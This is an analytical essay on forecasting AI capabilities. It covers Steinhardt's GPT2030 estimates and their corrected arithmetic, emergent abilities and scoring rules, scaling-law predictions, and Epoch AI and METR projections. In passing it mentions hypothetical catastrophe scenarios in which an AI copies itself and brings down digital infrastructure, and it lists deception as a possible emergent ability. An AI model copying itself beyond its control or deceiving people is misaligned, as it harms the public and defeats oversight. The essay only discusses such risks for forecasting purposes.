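The 125-fold speed comes from an earlier essay by Steinhardt, *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). A model produces each token through a series of matrix multiplications, about 160 in DeepMind's Chinchilla, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. But many chips can share a single multiplication if the operator cuts the matrix into square blocks and gives one to each chip.

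A chip also handles requests in batches, since reading a block from memory takes about as long for one request as for a hundred. Suppose the operator makes both the side of each block and the batch k times smaller. Each block then contains k² times fewer numbers, and the chip uses each number for k times fewer requests, so it does k³ times less arithmetic. But the chip now computes for only 1/k of the time and waits for memory for the rest. The multiplication therefore finishes k³ ÷ k = k² times sooner, and the chip's throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second across all users, falls by a factor of k.

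With k = 5, the model runs 25 times faster and each token costs five times as much. A model that already worked at 5 times human speed would then work at 125 times human speed.

Making each copy k² times faster reduces the number of copies by a factor of k³. With k = 5, one copy that is 25 times faster replaces 125 slower ones. Steinhardt stated this rule correctly but divided 1.8 million copies by 5 instead of 125, so he wrote that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days. The correct number is 14,400. The researcher Tom Davidson noticed the mistake, and Steinhardt corrected it.

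The rule also ignores latency, the fixed delay each time chips exchange results, which Steinhardt put at a microsecond or two per multiplication. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* agrees that without latency an operator could quadruple a model's speed for each doubling of the cost per token, indefinitely, but finds that latency is a critical limit on speed in practice. One common method of combining results across chips has a base delay of 30 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 machine, even for a single byte.

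If each of Chinchilla's 160 multiplications needed one such exchange, the delays alone would take 4.8 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to about 25 times human speed however many chips the operator added. To reach 125 times human speed, it would have to finish each multiplication, including the exchange, in 6 microseconds. Operators can avoid part of this delay with speculative decoding, for example, in which a small model generates several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. This can double the speed.

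Figures from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, show how much throughput real machines lose at higher speeds. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200, a thirtyfold loss. Under Steinhardt's rule, a tenfold gain in speed should reduce throughput only about threefold.

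### Changing one assumption at a time

The forecast of 1.8 million years is a product of several factors, so the result changes in proportion to each one, except training compute, where it changes with the square root. This makes it easy to see which assumptions matter most.

Steinhardt's list leaves out the ratio of model tokens to human tokens for the same work because he assumes it is 1. At 500 tokens a minute, a model would then need 30,000 tokens to do an hour of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour.

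Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as Steinhardt had them.

| Assumption | Steinhardt's value | Alternative | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute in 2030 | 10^28 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^26 to 3.0 × 10^30 | 0.4 to 31 million |
| Growth factor after the data correction | 100 | 12 to 200 | 0.2 to 3.6 million |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | 4 | 1 (no correction) | 0.45 million |
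| Human thinking speed, words per minute | 380 | 160 to 4,200 | 0.16 to 4.3 million |
| Tokens per word | 4/3 | 2 | 1.2 million |
| Tokens for an hour of human work | 30,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.05 to 0.5 million |

Training compute produces the widest spread. The alternatives in that row are the ends of the range published with the larger of the two projections, and they differ by nearly four orders of magnitude. Under the square-root rule, though, a tenfold error in compute changes the result only about threefold. Steinhardt used a narrower compute range from Metaculus, which gave him a result of 0.8 million to 9 million years. He then widened that result to 0.4 million to 10 million years to allow for uncertainty about data.

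Steinhardt did not widen the range to account for uncertainty in converting tokens to human work, which can change the answer almost as much. The study behind the figure of 380 words a minute found that people think in flashes of a few words. Written as full sentences, those thoughts come to about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt chose the lower number because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen. The higher number would cut the forecast to about 160,000 years and reduce GPT2030's speed from 5 times human speed to less than half of human speed. He grants that model words and human words are not equivalent. Models in 2023 were wordy, but they also wrote code and arguments with references that would take a person far longer to produce.

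The number of tokens GPT2030 could write depends mostly on training compute. How much human work those tokens would replace also depends on how many tokens the model needs to do a given amount of work, which varies by task. GPT-5 needs many more tokens than a person for software tasks but, according to Epoch AI, far fewer for translation.

Even for GPT-5, a model that already existed, Epoch AI's estimates of the equivalent human workforce varied widely with the method used. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If each token matched a human one, that would be the output of 80 million people working eight hours a day. An estimate based on software tasks gave between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

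Steinhardt warns in a footnote that his ranges are probably too narrow, because he forecast the main line of development and made no allowance for "other" possibilities. One of these turned out to be reasoning models, which can greatly increase the number of tokens used on a task.

### What Steinhardt calculated and what he judged

The years of work, the 125-fold speed and the daily learning are calculated from stated assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can replace it and redo the arithmetic. The rest of the forecast consists of judgements, some supported by much more evidence than others.

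Steinhardt chose the 5-fold speed by judgment, although he presents measurements with it. He thought speed beyond roughly that point would bring little practical benefit. In April 2023 his colleague Lev McKinney timed several models as they counted upwards from 1. GPT-4 produced 370 words a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo about 1,200. These figures describe only the starting point, because larger models run more slowly and better chips run them faster. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt could not tell which trend would have the larger effect.

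Steinhardt could extrapolate from trends in mathematics and programming, such as the rapid rise in MATH scores, and Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2028. He had no benchmark for hacking, but he expected it to improve along with programming and thought a model could search large bodies of code for flaws more patiently than people do. As further evidence, he said that ChatGPT had produced polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code to avoid detection. One reader replied that he had written such malware for a university project, another said that the linked article described something else, and Steinhardt removed the link.

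He estimates that the model could work for several days without supervision, but he calls this "very rough" and gives no trend or calculation to support it. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens, and he expected them to become more reliable, within limits.

This guess limits how useful the calculated work would be. Suppose GPT2030 does three days of human-speed work between checks, and each check takes a person half an hour. Checking 1.8 million years of work would then take about 220 million checks, or a year's work for 55,000 people. If the model could work for a month between checks, about 5,500 people would be enough. Steinhardt recognized that supervision would be a bottleneck, and he expected the largest effects on tasks that suit the model's skills, need little slow or costly data from the outside world, and either split into reliable steps or have results that can be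 checked automatically.

Mathematics meets all three conditions, and he concluded that GPT2030 could produce ten times the annual output of mathematicians every few days. This estimate combines the number of copies, which comes from the arithmetic above, with his judgment of whether each copy could do a mathematician's work. He gave about even odds that it could, as measured by a test he specified, but the "ten times" figure doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

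His critics mostly attacked the judgements. A commentator who posts as xuan accepted that models would get faster, run in parallel and train on more kinds of data, but rejected the prediction of superhuman skills. Experiments had shown that transformers often learn shortcuts for multi-step problems instead of a general procedure, and xuan did not see how more data or compute would fix that. Others answered that the experiments did not reflect how people use the models, for instance with tools, and that a better design might replace the transformer before 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, thought the date was too late, since earlier models would speed up the research.

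A different objection to the learning forecast was that the arithmetic may give the correct amount of experience but a poor idea of what the model would learn from it. A person with 2,500 years to study would look for gaps in their knowledge and follow up difficult questions, but a model that learns from its users gets whatever they happen to ask, and they tend to ask for things it already does well.

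Five months later, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), Steinhardt based four short catastrophe scenarios on GPT2030. In one, an AI that copies itself brings down the world's digital infrastructure, and another involves engineered pathogens. The model's skills are now premises, and a reader who starts with the scenarios can't tell which of those skills Steinhardt had calculated.

### GPT2030 and the models of late 2026

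Some of the forecasts can already be judged, four years before 2030 is over.

AI's mathematical ability has progressed at least as fast as Steinhardt expected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and helped solve problems that had long been open. Steinhardt proposed a more specific test, using five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that GPT2030 would prove a larger share of them than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and do so faster. FrontierMath checks final answers, not proofs, so a high score doesn't settle his question, but 50% now looks too low.

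Steinhardt had the least evidence for his forecast about hacking, but it has also held up well. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber capability. It then rated both of its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Steinhardt's prediction of a potent offensive threat has therefore come true by OpenAI's own assessment. His prediction that the model would be "superhuman" is harder to score because he never specified which humans it had to beat or at which tasks.

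Models have also reached the speed he forecast. SemiAnalysis reports speeds of 25 to 260 tokens per second, which is 3 to 31 times his figure for human thinking. OpenAI now sells extra speed, much as he imagined. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Ultrafast mode produces tokens up to 4.5 times faster and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. To work at 125 times human speed, a model would have to produce about 1,040 tokens per second, four times the highest speed SemiAnalysis reports.

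A model that generates text quickly doesn't always finish tasks quickly. In OpenAI's simulations of tasks on a computer, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72.6% of the time and took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still much slower than "31 times human speed" suggests.

Measured in tokens, the number of copies passed his forecast years early. His 1.5 million copies at human speed would produce about 1.1 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion a day in 2025, nearly 18 times as much, mainly because developers built much smaller models than the square-root rule implied. By that rule, GPT2030 would need about 16 trillion operations per token, whereas Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 100 to 600 billion. Capacity has kept growing since. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing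 power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. How much human work these tokens amount to again depends on the exchange rate.

The evidence on unsupervised work is mixed. The best models now have time horizons of many hours on software tasks, but they do much worse on whole projects that a client has to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, but still fell short on most projects.

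In Agents' Last Exam, researchers at Berkeley tested agents on more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Every agent they tried, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier, which requires long and reliable work, according to The College Fix. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since set a new overall record on the exam, but that gain could have come entirely from the easier tiers. The exam also doesn't isolate how long a model can run, because an agent may work for days without getting stuck and still hand in an architectural drawing that no client would pay for. The results therefore don't settle whether Steinhardt's figure of several days is right.

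For machine-learning research, he expected more specifically that GPT2030 would run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction. InfoCity reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to get that rating. A few months earlier, METR (2026) got less impressive results from agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People need roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each further 1% of improvement in the contest. After spending more than $10,000 on the agents, METR estimated their "expenditure horizon", a dollar measure of how far agents can take such work, at no more than $3,000. METR describes these runs as preliminary.

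The assumption about training compute, which affects the calculated work more than any other, can't yet be judged because OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-5. The assumed 10^28 FLOP is ten times what GPT-5 would have used even if it had followed the old pattern of hundredfold increases. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but those totals include the cost of running the models, so the size of any one training run can't be worked out from them. The success of the mathematics forecast doesn't support the figure of 10^28 either, because Steinhardt based that forecast on the trend in test scores and would have made the same one if he had assumed a tenth of the compute.

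## Predicting task scores from scale

Steinhardt forecast mathematics scores from past scores, without making assumptions about compute. A forecaster who starts from a model's training compute must make two conversions. The first uses a scaling law to convert compute into the model's error in predicting the next token. The second uses another rule to convert that error into a score on a downstream task, which is a task developers test the model on after training, such as answering exam questions.

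The first conversion works well, but the second often fails, for two reasons. The training error is an average over a huge amount of text, so a model can lower it by getting better at recipes and legal boilerplate while learning nothing about subtraction. A test also usually gives marks only for a correct answer, whereas the training error falls even if the correct answer becomes only slightly more likely. The error can therefore fall smoothly while a score stays at zero through several model sizes and then rises sharply.

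### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues named this pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

One of Wei and colleagues' curves shows results on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jump at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models make the same jump at 10^23 FLOP, five times as much compute. The table lists the points at which this and some other abilities appeared.

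| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
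| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The first row shows that a threshold can depend on how a model was trained and prompted, so it isn't a fact about the ability alone. Writing out the steps began to help a small model with eight-digit sums at about 3,500 times less compute than GPT-3 needed for shorter ones. Researchers had trained the small model specifically to show its steps, while GPT-3 had only seen a few examples in its input.

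The last row shows that it would also have been a mistake to conclude from GPT-3 that scale would never be enough. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at Word in Context, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying another. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times the compute. But the largest models of 2022 also scored at chance level on dozens of other tasks, and the curves did not show which would improve next.

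Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that steady improvement may look like a sudden jump if a test gives no credit for partly correct answers. They checked six tasks and found that the models had been assigning higher probability to the correct answers well before their scores improved. They still considered this explanation incomplete, because they had also found jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

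### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a theory. Suppose an answer has n tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, then

exact-match score = p^n

expected number of wrong tokens = n × (1 − p)

The table shows this calculation for a 10-token answer. The second column is the model's error on each token, −ln p, the quantity that scaling laws describe.

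| Chance of getting each token right | Error per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first improvement in per-token accuracy, from 0.5 to 0.8, removes an average of three wrong tokens per answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. The last improvement removes less than one wrong token and adds 55 points. The model improves gradually, but its score stays low until per-token accuracy is close to 1, because an exact match requires every token to be correct.

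A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Someone reading that score would conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores for longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions, and every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^n predicts, although the tokens of a sum are not independent.

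Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules. Of the cases that earlier researchers had labelled emergent by hand, more than 92% used either exact match or a rule that gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps did not show up under the other rules, so the high share is not simply a result of most tasks using only those two.

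The researchers also made an ability seem to appear suddenly in small image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

People often overstate the result by saying it explains emergence away. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A forecaster may also have good reason to care about the harsh scoring rule, since a single wrong digit makes a bank transfer wrong. The theory is still useful for forecasting, because a forecaster can measure something that changes early, such as the probability of each correct token, extrapolate it, and convert the extrapolated value into the score of interest.

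### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

The method requires an early signal, which some tasks don't seem to have. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against training error instead of compute.

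Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted this way. A small model trained for a long time got the same score as a large one trained briefly if they had the same error. Training error is therefore a better starting point than compute for predicting scores. It also accounts for an exception to the earlier thresholds, in which Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it had trained on more and cleaner text.

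On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), they stayed at chance until the error fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. At that error, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty made the difference, because a reading test with much the same format as MMLU, but with the answers in a passage that the model has just read, showed no threshold.

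They then rescored MMLU and its Chinese equivalent with two smoother rules. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75. That is the score of someone who knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25%:

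(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

On four-option questions with evenly spread correct answers, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. It can improve to 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly across the options, without learning a single answer. In one of the "mirage" paper's results, jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared under the Brier score, but a smooth Brier curve is evidence of growing ability only once the score is better than that of an uninformed guess. The paper's arithmetic experiments don't have this weakness, because they counted wrong tokens.

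Both sides were therefore right about some tasks. Exact match can manufacture a jump in arithmetic, while a threshold on MMLU appears under every rule that Du and colleagues tried. They can write the threshold as a formula. If η is the error at which an ability appears, and the error falls with the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, then a model has the ability once

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

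The threshold η becomes known only after some model has crossed it, so a forecaster can't use this to work out in advance how large the first such model must be. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may have no further thresholds to cross.

### Scores predicted before training ended

Under good conditions, developers can predict a large model's error from the results of much smaller models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final error on a body of internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

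OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the model has to write short Python functions. Here the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers did not extrapolate the pass rate directly. They took its logarithm for each problem, averaged the logarithms, and fitted

−average(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. A pass rate that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is invisible on an ordinary score sheet but is a full step on a logarithmic scale, so this is the same trick of measuring something that moves early.

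OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training finished. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and describes the predictions for four of the other groups as nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

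That one miss matters less than the method's requirement that every small model solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. The requirement exists because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI could therefore predict how quickly an existing ability would improve, but it had no data to fit for a problem that no small model ever solved.

The report also includes a trend that reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and earlier models had followed that pattern. GPT-4 did far better than the smaller models, although a forecaster extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score.

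### Detecting an ability early by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the case that OpenAI had to leave out, in which all available models score at chance on a task. They asked whether anyone can predict when a larger model will do better.

They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model leaves chance level at a higher training error than an ordinary one, so the threshold appears in weaker models. With more examples, it appears in weaker models still. Snell and colleagues describe each curve as a flat line with a bend:

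score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's training error, B is the score at chance level, and A is the slope after the bend. E is the error at which the bend occurs. They then fit a second equation for how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

In this equation, C is a constant, not compute. The last step is to follow the curve down to the handful of examples someone would put in an ordinary prompt. The value of E at that point is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

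They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the equations only to versions with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or very near chance, and checked the forecast against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in training error.

They then removed the best small models step by step to see how early the forecast would still have worked. The last column converts their result into time, assuming training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

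| Task | Compute ahead | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times | 15 months |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 14 months |
| CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times | 9 months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 7 months |

The GSM8K figure is somewhat generous because it counts the earliest success, even though a later attempt with better models narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues contrast these figures with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for an ability that was already present. Under the same growth assumption, a factor of 1,000 would give six years' warning.

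Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The two smaller models each solved 0.04%, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The forecast is conditional on someone training the larger model on the same data.

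A second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed only in its training text, showed the same dependence. It began to score above chance on MMLU earlier than the first version, as the method predicted. A forecast for one developer's models therefore doesn't apply to another's. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change within the model, or it may only bring out an ability the model already had. They add that the method may be less effective for agents, which may have to combine many different skills.

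### Why many scores do not follow a scaling law

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where predictability is lost. All three researchers from the "mirage" paper worked on it, as part of a larger group. The group followed each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks through every stage of scoring, using five families of open models.

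The first stage is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The second is the probability of that answer when only the offered options count. The third is the score, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the result for a single question followed training compute.

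On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only 40% did at the second stage, and even fewer did at the third. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scale because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change as models grow. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of a wrong option can differ by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one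 wrong option to another affects the score only when one of them is close to being the most probable.

In 2023 the smoother Brier score seemed to restore predictability, but it also depends on the wrong options, and in the 2024 experiments it recovered almost none of what was lost at the second stage. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they leave open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately.

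Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. A simple law fit 18 of them (39%), meaning that the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the training error. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

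Conclusions about scaling could depend on the details of measurement. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure the models' errors on a shared sample. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training sets looked better depended on whether that sample was web text or computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean scaling law, apparently because of differences such as the number of answer options.

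The 39% comes from fairly small models in one study and is not an estimate for all tasks. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make scores easier to predict. Some of the irregularity may also be ordinary error. They had to exclude one further task because the software had marked the wrong answers as correct. The earlier study also found that an average over dozens of tasks follows scale more closely than any single task does, so a forecaster can predict more reliably that a model will be better at exams in general than that it will pass the chemistry exam.

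The record of downstream scaling laws was still mixed as of August 2026, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on what small training runs can reveal about large ones. Its literature review concludes that careful scoring removes only some of the irregularity. The paper does report progress on the link between error and ability. Later experiments found that this link holds when model size, design or the way text is split into tokens changes, as long as the training data stay the same.

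A developer can meet that condition when planning its own next model, but someone imagining another company's model in 2030 can't, because nobody knows what that model will train on.

### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all of these experiments predict scores from pre-training, which was most of what mattered in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, and concluded that its exam abilities came mainly from pre-training.

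Since reasoning models arrived, two models with the same pre-training error can have different abilities, because reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's task scores without changing that error.

Epoch AI argues that scaling still applies, because reasoning models improve as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. It says many researchers had expected longer reasoning to become important, and that the technique started working once models were large enough. But it concedes that the size of the breakthrough would have been hard to predict from earlier results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, treats reasoning models separately and describes a shift during their training from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. If that is right, forecasters again have to predict when a jump will occur, this time as reinforcement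 learning compute increases.

Predictions for a finished model can also go wrong in more ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* points out that they have to account for several stages of training, each with its own settings to tune. An error at one stage carries over into the next.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Forecasters of leading models often extrapolate task scores directly, without using the training error. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, is the most thorough example.

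Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI finds no single compelling reason for this to stop before 2030. Growth of fourfold a year for five years would multiply compute by 1,024, which matches Epoch's forecast that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as the largest at the time of writing. The chips for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

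The second part predicts scores from inputs. Epoch AI's rule is that once performance on a task has begun to improve substantially with scale, further scaling tends to improve it predictably. Epoch AI bases its forecasts about scientific software and biology questions on this rule, and regards them as a minimum for 2030.

Selection partly explains how this fits with a law that holds for only 39% of tasks. Epoch AI projects only benchmarks on which models are already improving, which excludes many of the flat and erratic curves that Lourie and colleagues counted. Developers also work on popular benchmarks until the scores go up, whereas the smaller studies held the training method fixed and recorded whatever scores resulted.

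Selection limits the projections because they cannot cover tasks on which models have made no progress. Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without human help. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra helped solve mathematical problems that had long been open. This falls short of working without human help, but a forecaster who had taken the lack of a trend to mean that the ability was far off would have been badly surprised.

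Epoch AI notes that the projections could also be too high, because a benchmark may not represent the work it stands for or because developers may have trained their models too closely to it. It worries less about the second problem, because past benchmarks had it too and real abilities still improved alongside the scores. It also cautions that a high score may have little immediate practical effect. Even if a model could answer any question about a laboratory protocol, the drugs that regulators approve by 2030 are already in development, because clinical trials take years.

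Epoch AI declines to derive a date for general intelligence in AI, meaning the ability to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Nobody knows how much of that ability existing benchmarks cover, or how much more scaling the rest would need.

### METR's time horizons

A percentage score has a ceiling, so every benchmark trend ends at 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring ability in hours. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and lets a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

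chance of success = σ(s × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, s is the slope, and σ is the same curve the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. H is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Since H has no upper limit, a forecaster can plot its logarithm against the date and extend the line.

One estimate of the current pace comes from the capabilities index, which is rising 14 points a year. Each doubling of the horizon has corresponded to 5 points on the index. If that ratio still holds, the horizon is doubling about every four months.

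METR's newest horizon values exceed what its tasks can measure, which makes them unreliable, although the scale itself may have no upper limit. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take people 10 hours, and the slope is 0.6. A model that solves eight of them gets a horizon of about 50 hours, and one that solves nine gets about 127 hours, so a single task, perhaps one with a faulty checker, more than doubles the result. If a model solves all ten, those tasks set no upper limit on its horizon.

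Such values are already extrapolations, so a forecaster who extends the line from them is adding a second extrapolation. Lower values are easier to trust because the test contains many tasks on both sides of them, some that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails.

Even a well-measured horizon is easy to misread, because it is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. With the same slope, a model with a horizon of 50 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 10 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would care about the 99% figure, which also depends most on the assumed shape of the curve.

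Longer tasks would fix the measurement, but timing people on them would be expensive. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 working weeks for October 2028. To time people on just ten tasks of that length, METR would have to pay for about 6,800 hours of skilled work, or more than three years of one person's time.

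## Arguing from abilities that are assumed to emerge

Forecasters can extrapolate a time horizon only for tasks that models already complete some of the time. For abilities that no model has shown, many argue instead that because larger models have gained unexpected abilities before, the next one will gain a particular ability, such as long-term planning, deception or original science.

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

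1. Larger models have gained abilities that smaller models lacked and that nobody predicted.
2. The next model will be larger than today's.
3. So the next model will probably gain some ability that nobody has predicted.
4. Today's models lack ability X.
5. So the next model will gain ability X.

Statements 1 and 2 support statement 3 well. Some of the jumps behind statement 1 came from harsh scoring rules, as Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports, but others remained under more lenient scoring. Statement 5 doesn't follow from the rest unless we also assume that X is one of the abilities that will appear at the next model's scale, and past surprises don't show that it is.

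Some arithmetic shows how large the gap is. Suppose today's models lack 50 abilities, each equally likely to appear in the next model and independent of the others. If a forecaster is 95% sure that at least one will appear, the chance p of any particular one satisfies

1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.95

which gives p ≈ 0.06. The forecaster can be almost certain of a surprise and still have no reason to give X more than 6%. Real abilities are not equally likely, so there may be good grounds for a higher figure, but they have to be grounds about X. A chance of 6% may also be enough to justify preparing for a dangerous ability. In that case the size of the possible harm justifies the preparation, and the forecaster still shouldn't announce that X is coming.

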